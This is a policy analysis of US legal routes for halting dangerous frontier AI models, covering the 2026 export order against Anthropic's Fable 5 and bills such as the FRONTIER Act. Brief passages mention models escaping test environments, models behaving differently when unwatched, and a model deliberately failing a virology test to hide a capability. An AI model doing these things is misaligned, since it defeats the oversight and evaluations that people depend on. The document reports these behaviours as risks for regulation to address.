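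Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the remedy in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one vulnerability for which Fable 5 had written an exploit. All eight, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

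If those tests are right, a foreign intelligence service could get most of what the order withheld elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government published no technical evidence in reply. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He indicated that such evaluations were CAISI's job. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's statements are hard to reconcile without seeing CAISI's results, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

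An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the government made the government's motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the export order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

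Anthropic's statement supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power in an essay earlier that month. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the proposal, which would limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would also require a third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. The June order arguably met the requirement for a third-party assessment, since the evidence came from Amazon, but Amazon's independence is questionable because it invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

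### Whether using a model is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out Lutnick's two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence.

The first ground has a procedural problem. The U.S. Code permits interim controls on technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed these steps. Two of them, Representatives Obernolte and Lieu, later introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Kessler later told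 Congress that the BIS letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because BIS can issue such letters without other departments' approval. His statement does not settle whether the government had to identify the technology first.

The second ground is narrower than the order. The published BIS regulation concerns military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries such as Iran and North Korea, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for imposing a worldwide restriction on that basis.

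Both grounds also depend on the idea that a person who uses a model remotely has received an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control:

- **The model's parameters.** These fit export law best, but they stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **Its answers.** An answer could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.
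- **Any use of the model at all.** This is the broadest theory and the one closest to the June order.

Past practice weighs against the broadest theory. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

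Commerce could answer that access to a model amounts to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of the model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do so, yet BIS does not treat releasing that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make releasing ordinary software an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

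Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The lawyers who could examine the letter's stated grounds were more doubtful. On balance, their analysis suggests that Commerce would have struggled to defend a ban on all foreign use, though it might have defended controls on the model's parameters or on particular dangerous answers.

No court ruled on the order, which shows that an order lasting a few weeks can seriously damage a business and end before a judge reviews it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its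 law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

The government can therefore threaten to use the same theory again. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review now has to consider that Anthropic reportedly had its model tested in advance and the government still stopped it three days after launch.

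### Using the same route for a biological danger

Export law gives Commerce a stronger basis for acting against a biological danger than it had in June. BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* lets the agency send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item to design or produce biological weapons "anywhere in the world". Officials would not have to extend a rule about a few countries to cover everyone else. They could also act within hours, because the regulation lets them give notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

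This regulation still applies only to exports and similar transfers, so the argument about remote access would come up again. A second regulation might avoid that argument. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, American companies and individuals may not "support" biological weapons work without a licence, and support includes performing a service they know may assist such work. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that "could involve" such support. A developer that runs a model for its customers is providing a service, so BIS would not have to show that anything had been exported. This second regulation also covers services for military intelligence in certain countries, but the regulation was not one of the two grounds that Mayer Brown found in the June letter.

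Suppose CAISI found that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, and that users could easily bypass its safeguards. BIS could order the developer to obtain a licence before serving foreign customers. BIS would have a good argument for the order if it could connect the danger to identifiable customers or types of request. A ban on all foreign use would be harder to defend, because nearly everyone affected would be using the chatbot for essays, spreadsheets and other work unrelated to weapons.

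A larger weakness is that an export order may not stop Americans from using a dangerous model. An American could misuse a biological model, and the FBI concluded that an American sent the anthrax letters of 2001. In June, Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. If developers respond by building nationality checks, the next order could leave every American user with access to the dangerous model. The regulation on support refers to weapons work in "any country or destination worldwide", which might include the United States, but BIS would then be using an export rule to stop a domestic service.

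An export order also would not deal fully with a model that only the developer's staff use, because it could bar foreign employees while their American colleagues kept using it. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Export rules generally exempt published software, so they would be poorly suited to controlling a biological design model whose parameters were already available to download.

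Commerce would also have to decide how much danger justified an order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts restricting a model only when it adds materially to what an adversary could already do with restricting any model that has a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence in June depended on the first approach. The second is easier to administer, and the case for it is stronger in biology, where an outbreak could spread before anyone had proved that the model made a difference. But many models contain considerable knowledge of virology, so officials who acted on capability alone could justify restricting most of them. Hoefer notes that the government has published no standard linking CAISI's findings to restrictions.

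Executive Order 14409 may not fill that gap for biology, since Axios describes its formal assessment process as one for cyber capabilities.

### Asking a court to intervene

Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 try to restrain AI developers without giving regulators new powers. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the technology. California courts can issue injunctions under those laws, but private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, which may be difficult when the main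 harm they fear has not happened yet.

California sued OpenAI four days later over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state starts from an easier position than the nonprofits because it can point to an attack that has already happened. Both cases were less than a month old in early December, too new for a court to have decided either on its merits.

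## The case for a time-limited federal emergency power

Supporters of an emergency power would let companies train and release models without permission, require the companies to report serious events, and allow the government to intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. The FRONTIER Act is the most developed version of this position. Obernolte, its Republican sponsor, says the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the lead Democrat, argues that Congress needs to act before the next major incident.

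The argument for a time limit is that officials facing a possible biological attack may have to act on incomplete evidence. A temporary order lets them do so, but it expires unless they can then prove their case. The argument against requiring approval for every release is that it would delay many harmless models to catch a few dangerous ones, since most models will never come close to causing a catastrophe.

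The June order to Anthropic gave supporters another argument. A week later, in a commentary on the Great American AI Act, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote that the episode showed the need to deal with such risks in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way. Obernolte and Trahan had released the act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, at the start of the month. It also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. LawAI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with less preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

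The sponsors moved in that direction on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same broader framework. The new bill leaves out the workforce and literacy programmes and displaces fewer state laws.

### Three tiers of developer

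The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives places developers in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and obey emergency orders, however little they earn.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. They must register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
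- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also retain a licensed assessor, who reports to the department at least every six months.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the outside auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, while the outside assessor judges whether its safety practices are good enough. If a framework allowed the release of any model that passed one easy biology test, a company could follow it and satisfy the auditor but still fail the assessment.

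A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day. This penalty would apply to every frontier developer, including start-ups that could ignore California's law without being fined.

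Fewer reports would not necessarily mean safer models. *Congress moves at tech pace* supports the pressure that mandatory reporting would put on a company whose models keep escaping from their test environments. But it points out that if the escapes appeared to stop, the company might have trained its models either not to try or to try only when nobody was watching.

### How close the catastrophe has to be

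The emergency power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition would not require the Secretary of Commerce to show that anyone was planning an attack. If a public chatbot could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and anyone could bypass its safeguards, the Secretary could argue that the risk was already present.

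The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Courts normally follow a statute's own definitions, which favours the Secretary, but a judge might be reluctant to let officials shut down a major product over a danger with no particular date or suspect. The bill also does not say how likely the harm has to be.

The bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere in substantially similar form, unless the other source is also a general-purpose model. That limit would have mattered in June, because Anthropic had defended Fable 5 by showing that eight other models could produce the same exploit. To qualify for the exclusion, a developer whose chatbot explained a dangerous laboratory technique could cite a textbook that also explained it, but not a rival's chatbot. The developer might have more success with a separate clause, which covers only weapons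 assistance that is "not publicly available" and does not say whether help from another chatbot counts as public.

### What happens after a dangerous test result

A developer might test a model before release and find that it can give a novice effective help with a biological weapon. If nobody has stolen or misused the model and it remains under control, the result is not a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour rule does not apply. What the government learns, and when, depends on the developer's tier.

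A developer in the lowest tier might not have to tell anyone. It must publish a report when it releases the model, including the results of any risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework. But the bill doesn't require a company of that size to have a framework or carry out assessments.

A large developer must assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must publish the results by the time of release. It may remove sensitive details from the public version, but must send the full version to the Commerce Department. If the developer uses the model internally, it must also send a summary of the resulting risks, normally every three months.

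The bill is weaker here than its sponsors describe. The Office of Rep. Trahan says large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models. The bill would require the department to create a confidential channel for such reports, but the only reports it clearly requires developers to send through it are summaries about internal use. A finding about what the public could do with an unreleased model might therefore stay inside the company until release day, much as it could in California.

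A very large developer would have less control over the information because its assessor could see the test result. If new capabilities invalidated the assessor's last favourable report, the assessor would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the department and the developer. But both that deadline and the 72-hour deadline for referring an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary would start when the assessor reaches its conclusion, not when the developer runs its test.

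The duty to refer applies only if the model also fails the bill's standard for acceptable risk, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor might decide that a dangerous model met that standard because it greatly accelerated vaccine research. The Secretary's own power has no such condition, so the Secretary could restrict a model that the assessor had accepted.

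### From provisional order to final order

An emergency order would have two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order after preliminarily determining that a model's development, deployment or internal use presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary would notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it.

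Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for an expedited hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days, unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one. The Secretary could not then issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

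At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. It also lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the official who issued the order would control the first review of it.

A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The time limit therefore makes the government justify the order again at least every 90 days. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a model could remain halted indefinitely.

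Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic said in June that it had received no specific details of the problem. Under these rules, the government would have had to tell it what would get the order lifted. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the danger has passed, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. The Secretary must also send each order to four congressional committees within three days. Only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order have to be published, so a company could be under a provisional order without the public knowing.

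The bill's main weakness on fairness is the delay before a court can intervene. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The judge could overturn the order if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious", a deferential standard under which the judge checks whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. But until there was a final order, a court could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could last 45 days, compared with 18 for the June restrictions, and if the Secretary then let it lapse, a court might never decide whether it had been justified.

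An order could also have a weak technical basis. Before making a final order, the Secretary must apply the department's methods for judging the type of danger in question, but only if the department has published some. The bill doesn't require it to do so, which gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a reason not to publish any.

Anyone who violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

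### The exclusive route

The emergency power would be the only lawful way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore any other restriction imposed on that ground and sue to have it declared invalid. This is the bill's most direct response to the June order. It would stop officials from using export law to avoid the hearing, the written reasons and the deadlines.

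The protection from the exclusivity clause depends on the government's reason for acting. Commerce Secretary Lutnick justified the June letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. If a court accepted that as the real reason, the clause might not apply, and the government could still use export law. The same would be true of a biological danger that threatened fewer than 50 people. So the government would have to follow the careful new procedure for the gravest dangers but could use older, vaguer laws for lesser ones.

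### Other versions of the power

Two other House bills divide the same job differently. Congress has enacted none of the three.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | General-purpose models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Models that the Commerce Department designates by capability or other thresholds | Models whose training used over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model |
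| **Deadline for reports** | 72 hours | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk | 15 days |
| **Biological capability found in a test** | Not an incident in itself | Reportable | Not among the incidents that Tom's Hardware lists |
| **Who can halt a model** | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody | Department of Homeland Security |
| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million a day for reporting violations; $10 million a day for defying an order | $2 million a day | $20 million a day for defying an order |
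| **Status in early December 2026** | Introduced on 23 July; sponsor has announced an updated version | Introduced by Rep. Moran; text dated 23 June | Introduced in July |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act. Moran's text in the U.S. House requires a report when a developer knows or reasonably believes that a model could give would-be makers of biological weapons help they would otherwise lack, on a scale that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The developer in the earlier example would have seven days to report its test result. The Commerce Department would choose which models to cover, partly based on their capabilities, so it could also include biological design models.

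The same bill requires reports of some near misses, but only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. If a user obtained dangerous advice from a chatbot and gave up because he could not follow it, the developer would have to report this as long as serious harm had been reasonably likely. The developer would probably not have to report a missing filter that an engineer noticed and restored before release.

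Moran's bill also addresses developers' fear that an honest report will be used against them. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use it to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Officials could still use the information to prevent or respond to a public danger. If Congress passed both bills, that exception would probably let the Secretary rely on a report when issuing an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. A developer would then be safe from a fine over the problem it reported but could still lose its product, which it may fear more.

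The AI Kill Switch Act focuses more on whether a company can obey an order, which the FRONTIER Act takes for granted. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents that developers would have to report under the Kill Switch Act. They include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, both well below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. Developers would also have to report a model that hides a capability from those monitoring it. For example, a developer would probably have to report a model that deliberately failed a virology test, but would not have to report one that passed.

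The two bills with stop orders would conflict if Congress passed them unchanged. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the act's own emergency section. Without such a reference, the Department of Homeland Security could lose much of its new power. Congress would also need to choose between Homeland Security and the Department of Commerce. Trahan prefers Commerce because that would place responsibility "out in the open where the public can see it" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Homeland Security has more experience of emergencies, but its decisions might be less visible.

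Anthropic drafted a narrower version and circulated it in Congress. Politico published the confidential bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

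The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the government act before a judge hears the case, which may leave the developer without its product for weeks, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge. American courts can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is strong, so requiring a court order need not be slow. The requirement would be a greater obstacle when officials had a credible warning but had not yet tested the model, which is also when a mistaken order is most likely. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act alone for a few days and then requiring a judge's approval.

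Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later proposed going further than the company's draft. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would apply even without a finding of imminent danger, so the plan goes beyond an emergency power, although Amodei opposes a general pause. As of early December, the plan was an outline rather than a bill.

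### Whether officials would know in time

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the high threshold, which could also lead the government to use the emergency power too late. Delay matters more in biology than in most fields because an order cannot take back advice that a user has already copied or a pathogen that someone has already released.

The bill partly answers this objection. The Secretary can restrict training and internal use as well as public products, even if nobody has been hurt. The more serious problem is that an official can act early only if someone reports the danger early, and the bill does not clearly require early reports from any developer outside the top tier.

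The bill also gives the Commerce Department little power to find out for itself. It does not authorize officials to issue subpoenas or test a model. Supporters can reply that the department could order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time and read the assessor's unredacted files. But for a large developer outside the top tier, the department would get only a redacted audit report, and a developer in the lowest tier would have no auditor at all. The AI Incident Reporting Act does grant the power to issue subpoenas and inspect records, but only to enforce its own reporting rules.

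The office that would receive this information might also be weak. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. However, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the position appears only in the definitions. The earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the government pay technical experts above normal civil service rates, but the new bill has neither provision. The fees it would charge developers would cover only the registration system.

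The earlier draft would also have established CAISI in law, according to Lori Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, which already tests models for the government. According to the LessWrong post, little can be expected of CAISI after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but a new office probably wouldn't do better. Congress could fund the office later through its annual spending bills. Until then, the Secretary would have few people to provide the technical judgement that the power depends on. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

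The timetable adds to the problem. The Secretary could use the emergency power as soon as the bill became law, but the channel for incident reports could take another 180 days. The department would have the same 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire one. If the department took the full 180 days and licensed an assessor immediately afterwards, assessments, the most likely way to discover a dangerous biological capability, might not start until about 18 months after the Secretary gained the power to act on one.

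### Thresholds and whistleblowers

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, and it reflects Franklin's view that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If a later model reached today's level of biological capability with half the computing, only Congress could bring it within the act.

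Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident. However, the department would not have to read the report, and the channel is not designed for reporting dangerous test results or a company's failure to follow its own framework. The bill also doesn't protect the employee from being fired.

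The bill's lack of whistleblower protection is hard to defend, because the bill depends so much on what developers disclose. In the lower tiers, an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a worrying result. California's protection for such employees might survive, because the bill's preemption clause covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting by developers but doesn't mention retaliation. Employees in states without a similar law would have to rely on more general protections.

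### The dispute over state laws

Preemption has caused the most political trouble. The sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state rules. The bill would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three would therefore lose most of their force, two possibly before taking effect.

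The June draft would have displaced a wider range of laws for a shorter time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, listed among the draft's targets a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated images, sound and video. Neither is mainly about catastrophic risk, so both would probably survive the FRONTIER Act. Some critics welcomed the change. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions. The consumer group Public Knowledge also moved from criticism to support, according to Capitol Releases.

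However, the preemption clause in the introduced text has no end date. The June draft set a three-year term, which Roll Call was still reporting in September. States could not regulate these subjects again unless Congress changed the law, so no state could step in if the federal office turned out to be weak.

The preemption clause also covers more than the federal duties that would replace the state laws. Those duties apply only to general-purpose models above the computing threshold, while the clause refers to any "AI model" and any company that builds one. A state probably could not require the maker of a small biological design model to report a catastrophic near miss, even though the maker would have no federal duty to report it. This is the clause's most serious flaw for biology, and Congress could fix it by limiting preemption to the models that the act regulates.

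Preemption would begin when the bill became law, but developers might have no federal channel for incident reports for another 180 days. During that time, California might be unable to enforce its reporting duty, and the federal duty would not yet work.

In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, with higher penalties than California's SB 53 allows. Assessors could also refer breaches of the assessment rules to them. If the new office set up the system for sharing reports, state officials would learn more about the largest developers than they now do under SB 53. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. That test is reasonable, and the bill comes closest to meeting it for the few companies in the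 top tier.

### Prospects in Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, called for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during tests, a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI safety bill had enough support to advance, according to Roll Call. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump opposed new restrictions. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with Senator Amy Klobuchar on a separate bill but had not released its details.

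On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision could still change any of the provisions that critics object to, but the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress elected in November.

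## The case for requiring approval before release

Under an approval rule, a developer could not release a model until a regulator or licensed assessor had accepted that it was safe enough. Supporters think an emergency power to halt a model comes too late, because by the time officials learn that a public chatbot can guide someone through making a pathogen, a user may already have that guidance. Before release, the developer can still fix the model or withhold it.

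Proposals of this kind go back to at least 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model law that would require developers to obtain certification from independent auditors. The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, thought it unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer "always" being responsible. A bipartisan Senate bill that year would have created an office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

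LawAI said the June 2026 order to Anthropic abruptly created a "de facto licensing regime". Supporters of approval can argue that the government has already shown it will decide which models the public may use, so Congress should at least write down the criteria.

### Why biology strengthens the argument

Many product rules tolerate some failures because the maker can recall the product, as carmakers do with faulty brakes, and compensate the victims. But an infectious pathogen spreads without further help from the model that contributed to it, so switching off the model would not slow the outbreak. If the model is open-weight, its developer cannot recall it after release, so a government can control every copy only before then.

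Compensation has limits too. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that a single failure, such as a model helping with a bioweapon, could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. It proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for catastrophic harm even if it was careful. But liability may not be enough for damage on that scale. If a company worth $100 billion contributed to an outbreak that cost $1 trillion, it could pay at most a tenth of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

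Whether a review is worth the delay depends partly on how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster and how reliably the review would catch the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a three-month review would cost the public $3 billion in delayed benefits and a model-assisted outbreak would cost $1 trillion. If releasing the model without a review carried a 1% chance of such an outbreak, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and a review that reliably caught the danger would be worth the delay. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $1 billion, and the review would cost more than it saved. The break-even chance is 0.3%, or 0.6% if the review would catch only half the dangers.

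Supporters would add that deaths, unlike a delay, are permanent, which may justify waiting even if the probability of deaths is below the break-even point. This preference is reasonable, but nobody can measure such a small probability for a new model. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for models that already show worrying biological capability, and weak for routine updates to models that do not.

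### Who has to prove what

An approval rule requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, while an emergency power requires the government to show that the model is dangerous. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear.

Suppose a new chatbot outscores virologists on a written exam, but nobody has tested whether it helps a novice in a laboratory. Under an emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify a halt using the exam score while the chatbot remained available. An approval rule would instead require the developer to run the missing experiment or find other convincing evidence before release.

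Requiring approval also weakens a developer's incentive to avoid tests that could justify a stop order, because the developer cannot release its model if required results are missing. This is one of the best arguments for approval, although the developer would still have a reason to choose tests likely to reassure the assessor.

The standard of proof is harder to settle. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to prove "the safety, security, and net public benefit" of each one, and prohibiting release if they fail. The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's benefits against its dangers, but a developer does not need a favourable finding before releasing the model.

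The institute's 2024 recommendations are not entirely consistent on this point. They also propose letting auditors prohibit a release if they identify a "significant unresolved risk", which suggests that the auditor must find something wrong. The chatbot in the virology example would fail the first standard because its developer had not proved it safe, but it would fail the second only if an unanswered question counted as an unresolved risk. Many new models will leave some question unanswered, so a statute would have to choose between the two standards.

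An approval law would also have to say how much evidence is enough. A developer can show that a hundred novices did no better with its chatbot than with a search engine, but it cannot show that no user will ever find a dangerous use. A law that demanded certainty would therefore amount to a ban on release.

### The AI Threat Prevention Act

The AI Threat Prevention Act, which Hamza Chaudhry wrote for the Future of Life Institute, is the most recent proposal for a check before release. The institute justifies it by arguing that AI systems can enable cyberattacks, could help build chemical and biological weapons, and evade human control.

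The act combines compulsory independent testing with a ban on the most dangerous systems. A developer whose chatbot failed a biology test could add safeguards and try again, but no safeguard would make a banned system legal. The ban therefore needs a clear boundary. If the law defined banned systems by what they could do, someone would have to build and test a system to learn whether building it was legal. A definition based on the training data or the intended purpose would warn developers earlier but might miss a model that was unintentionally dangerous.

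Someone must judge the results of any required test, but the institute's summary of the act does not name a body to do so. The institute's 2024 recommendations called for auditors employed or accredited by the government, with no financial conflict of interest. Under those recommendations, a central federal authority, perhaps starting inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce, would oversee the system. Developers would need a licence to distribute a covered model and would be monitored afterwards. The 2026 act may differ on any of these points.

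The Future of Life Institute also proposed in 2024 that the rules should cover a model if it passed any one of several thresholds, such as 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data, or a set score on a test of capability or risk. A small model that took little computation to train could therefore still be covered. However, these thresholds were for general-purpose systems. The institute separately recommended secure testing facilities for systems that could pose a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, and restrictions on using dangerous research to train specialised models. A biological design model might therefore have to be tested without needing a licence.

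A government that requires approval still needs the power to halt a model later, because assessors can miss dangers and users can discover new ways around the safeguards. Officials had reportedly approved Fable 5 before they restricted it in June. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) combined permits, based on private audits, with emergency powers. The 2024 version also provided for compensating innocent parties harmed by an emergency intervention.

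### Requiring a test without requiring a pass

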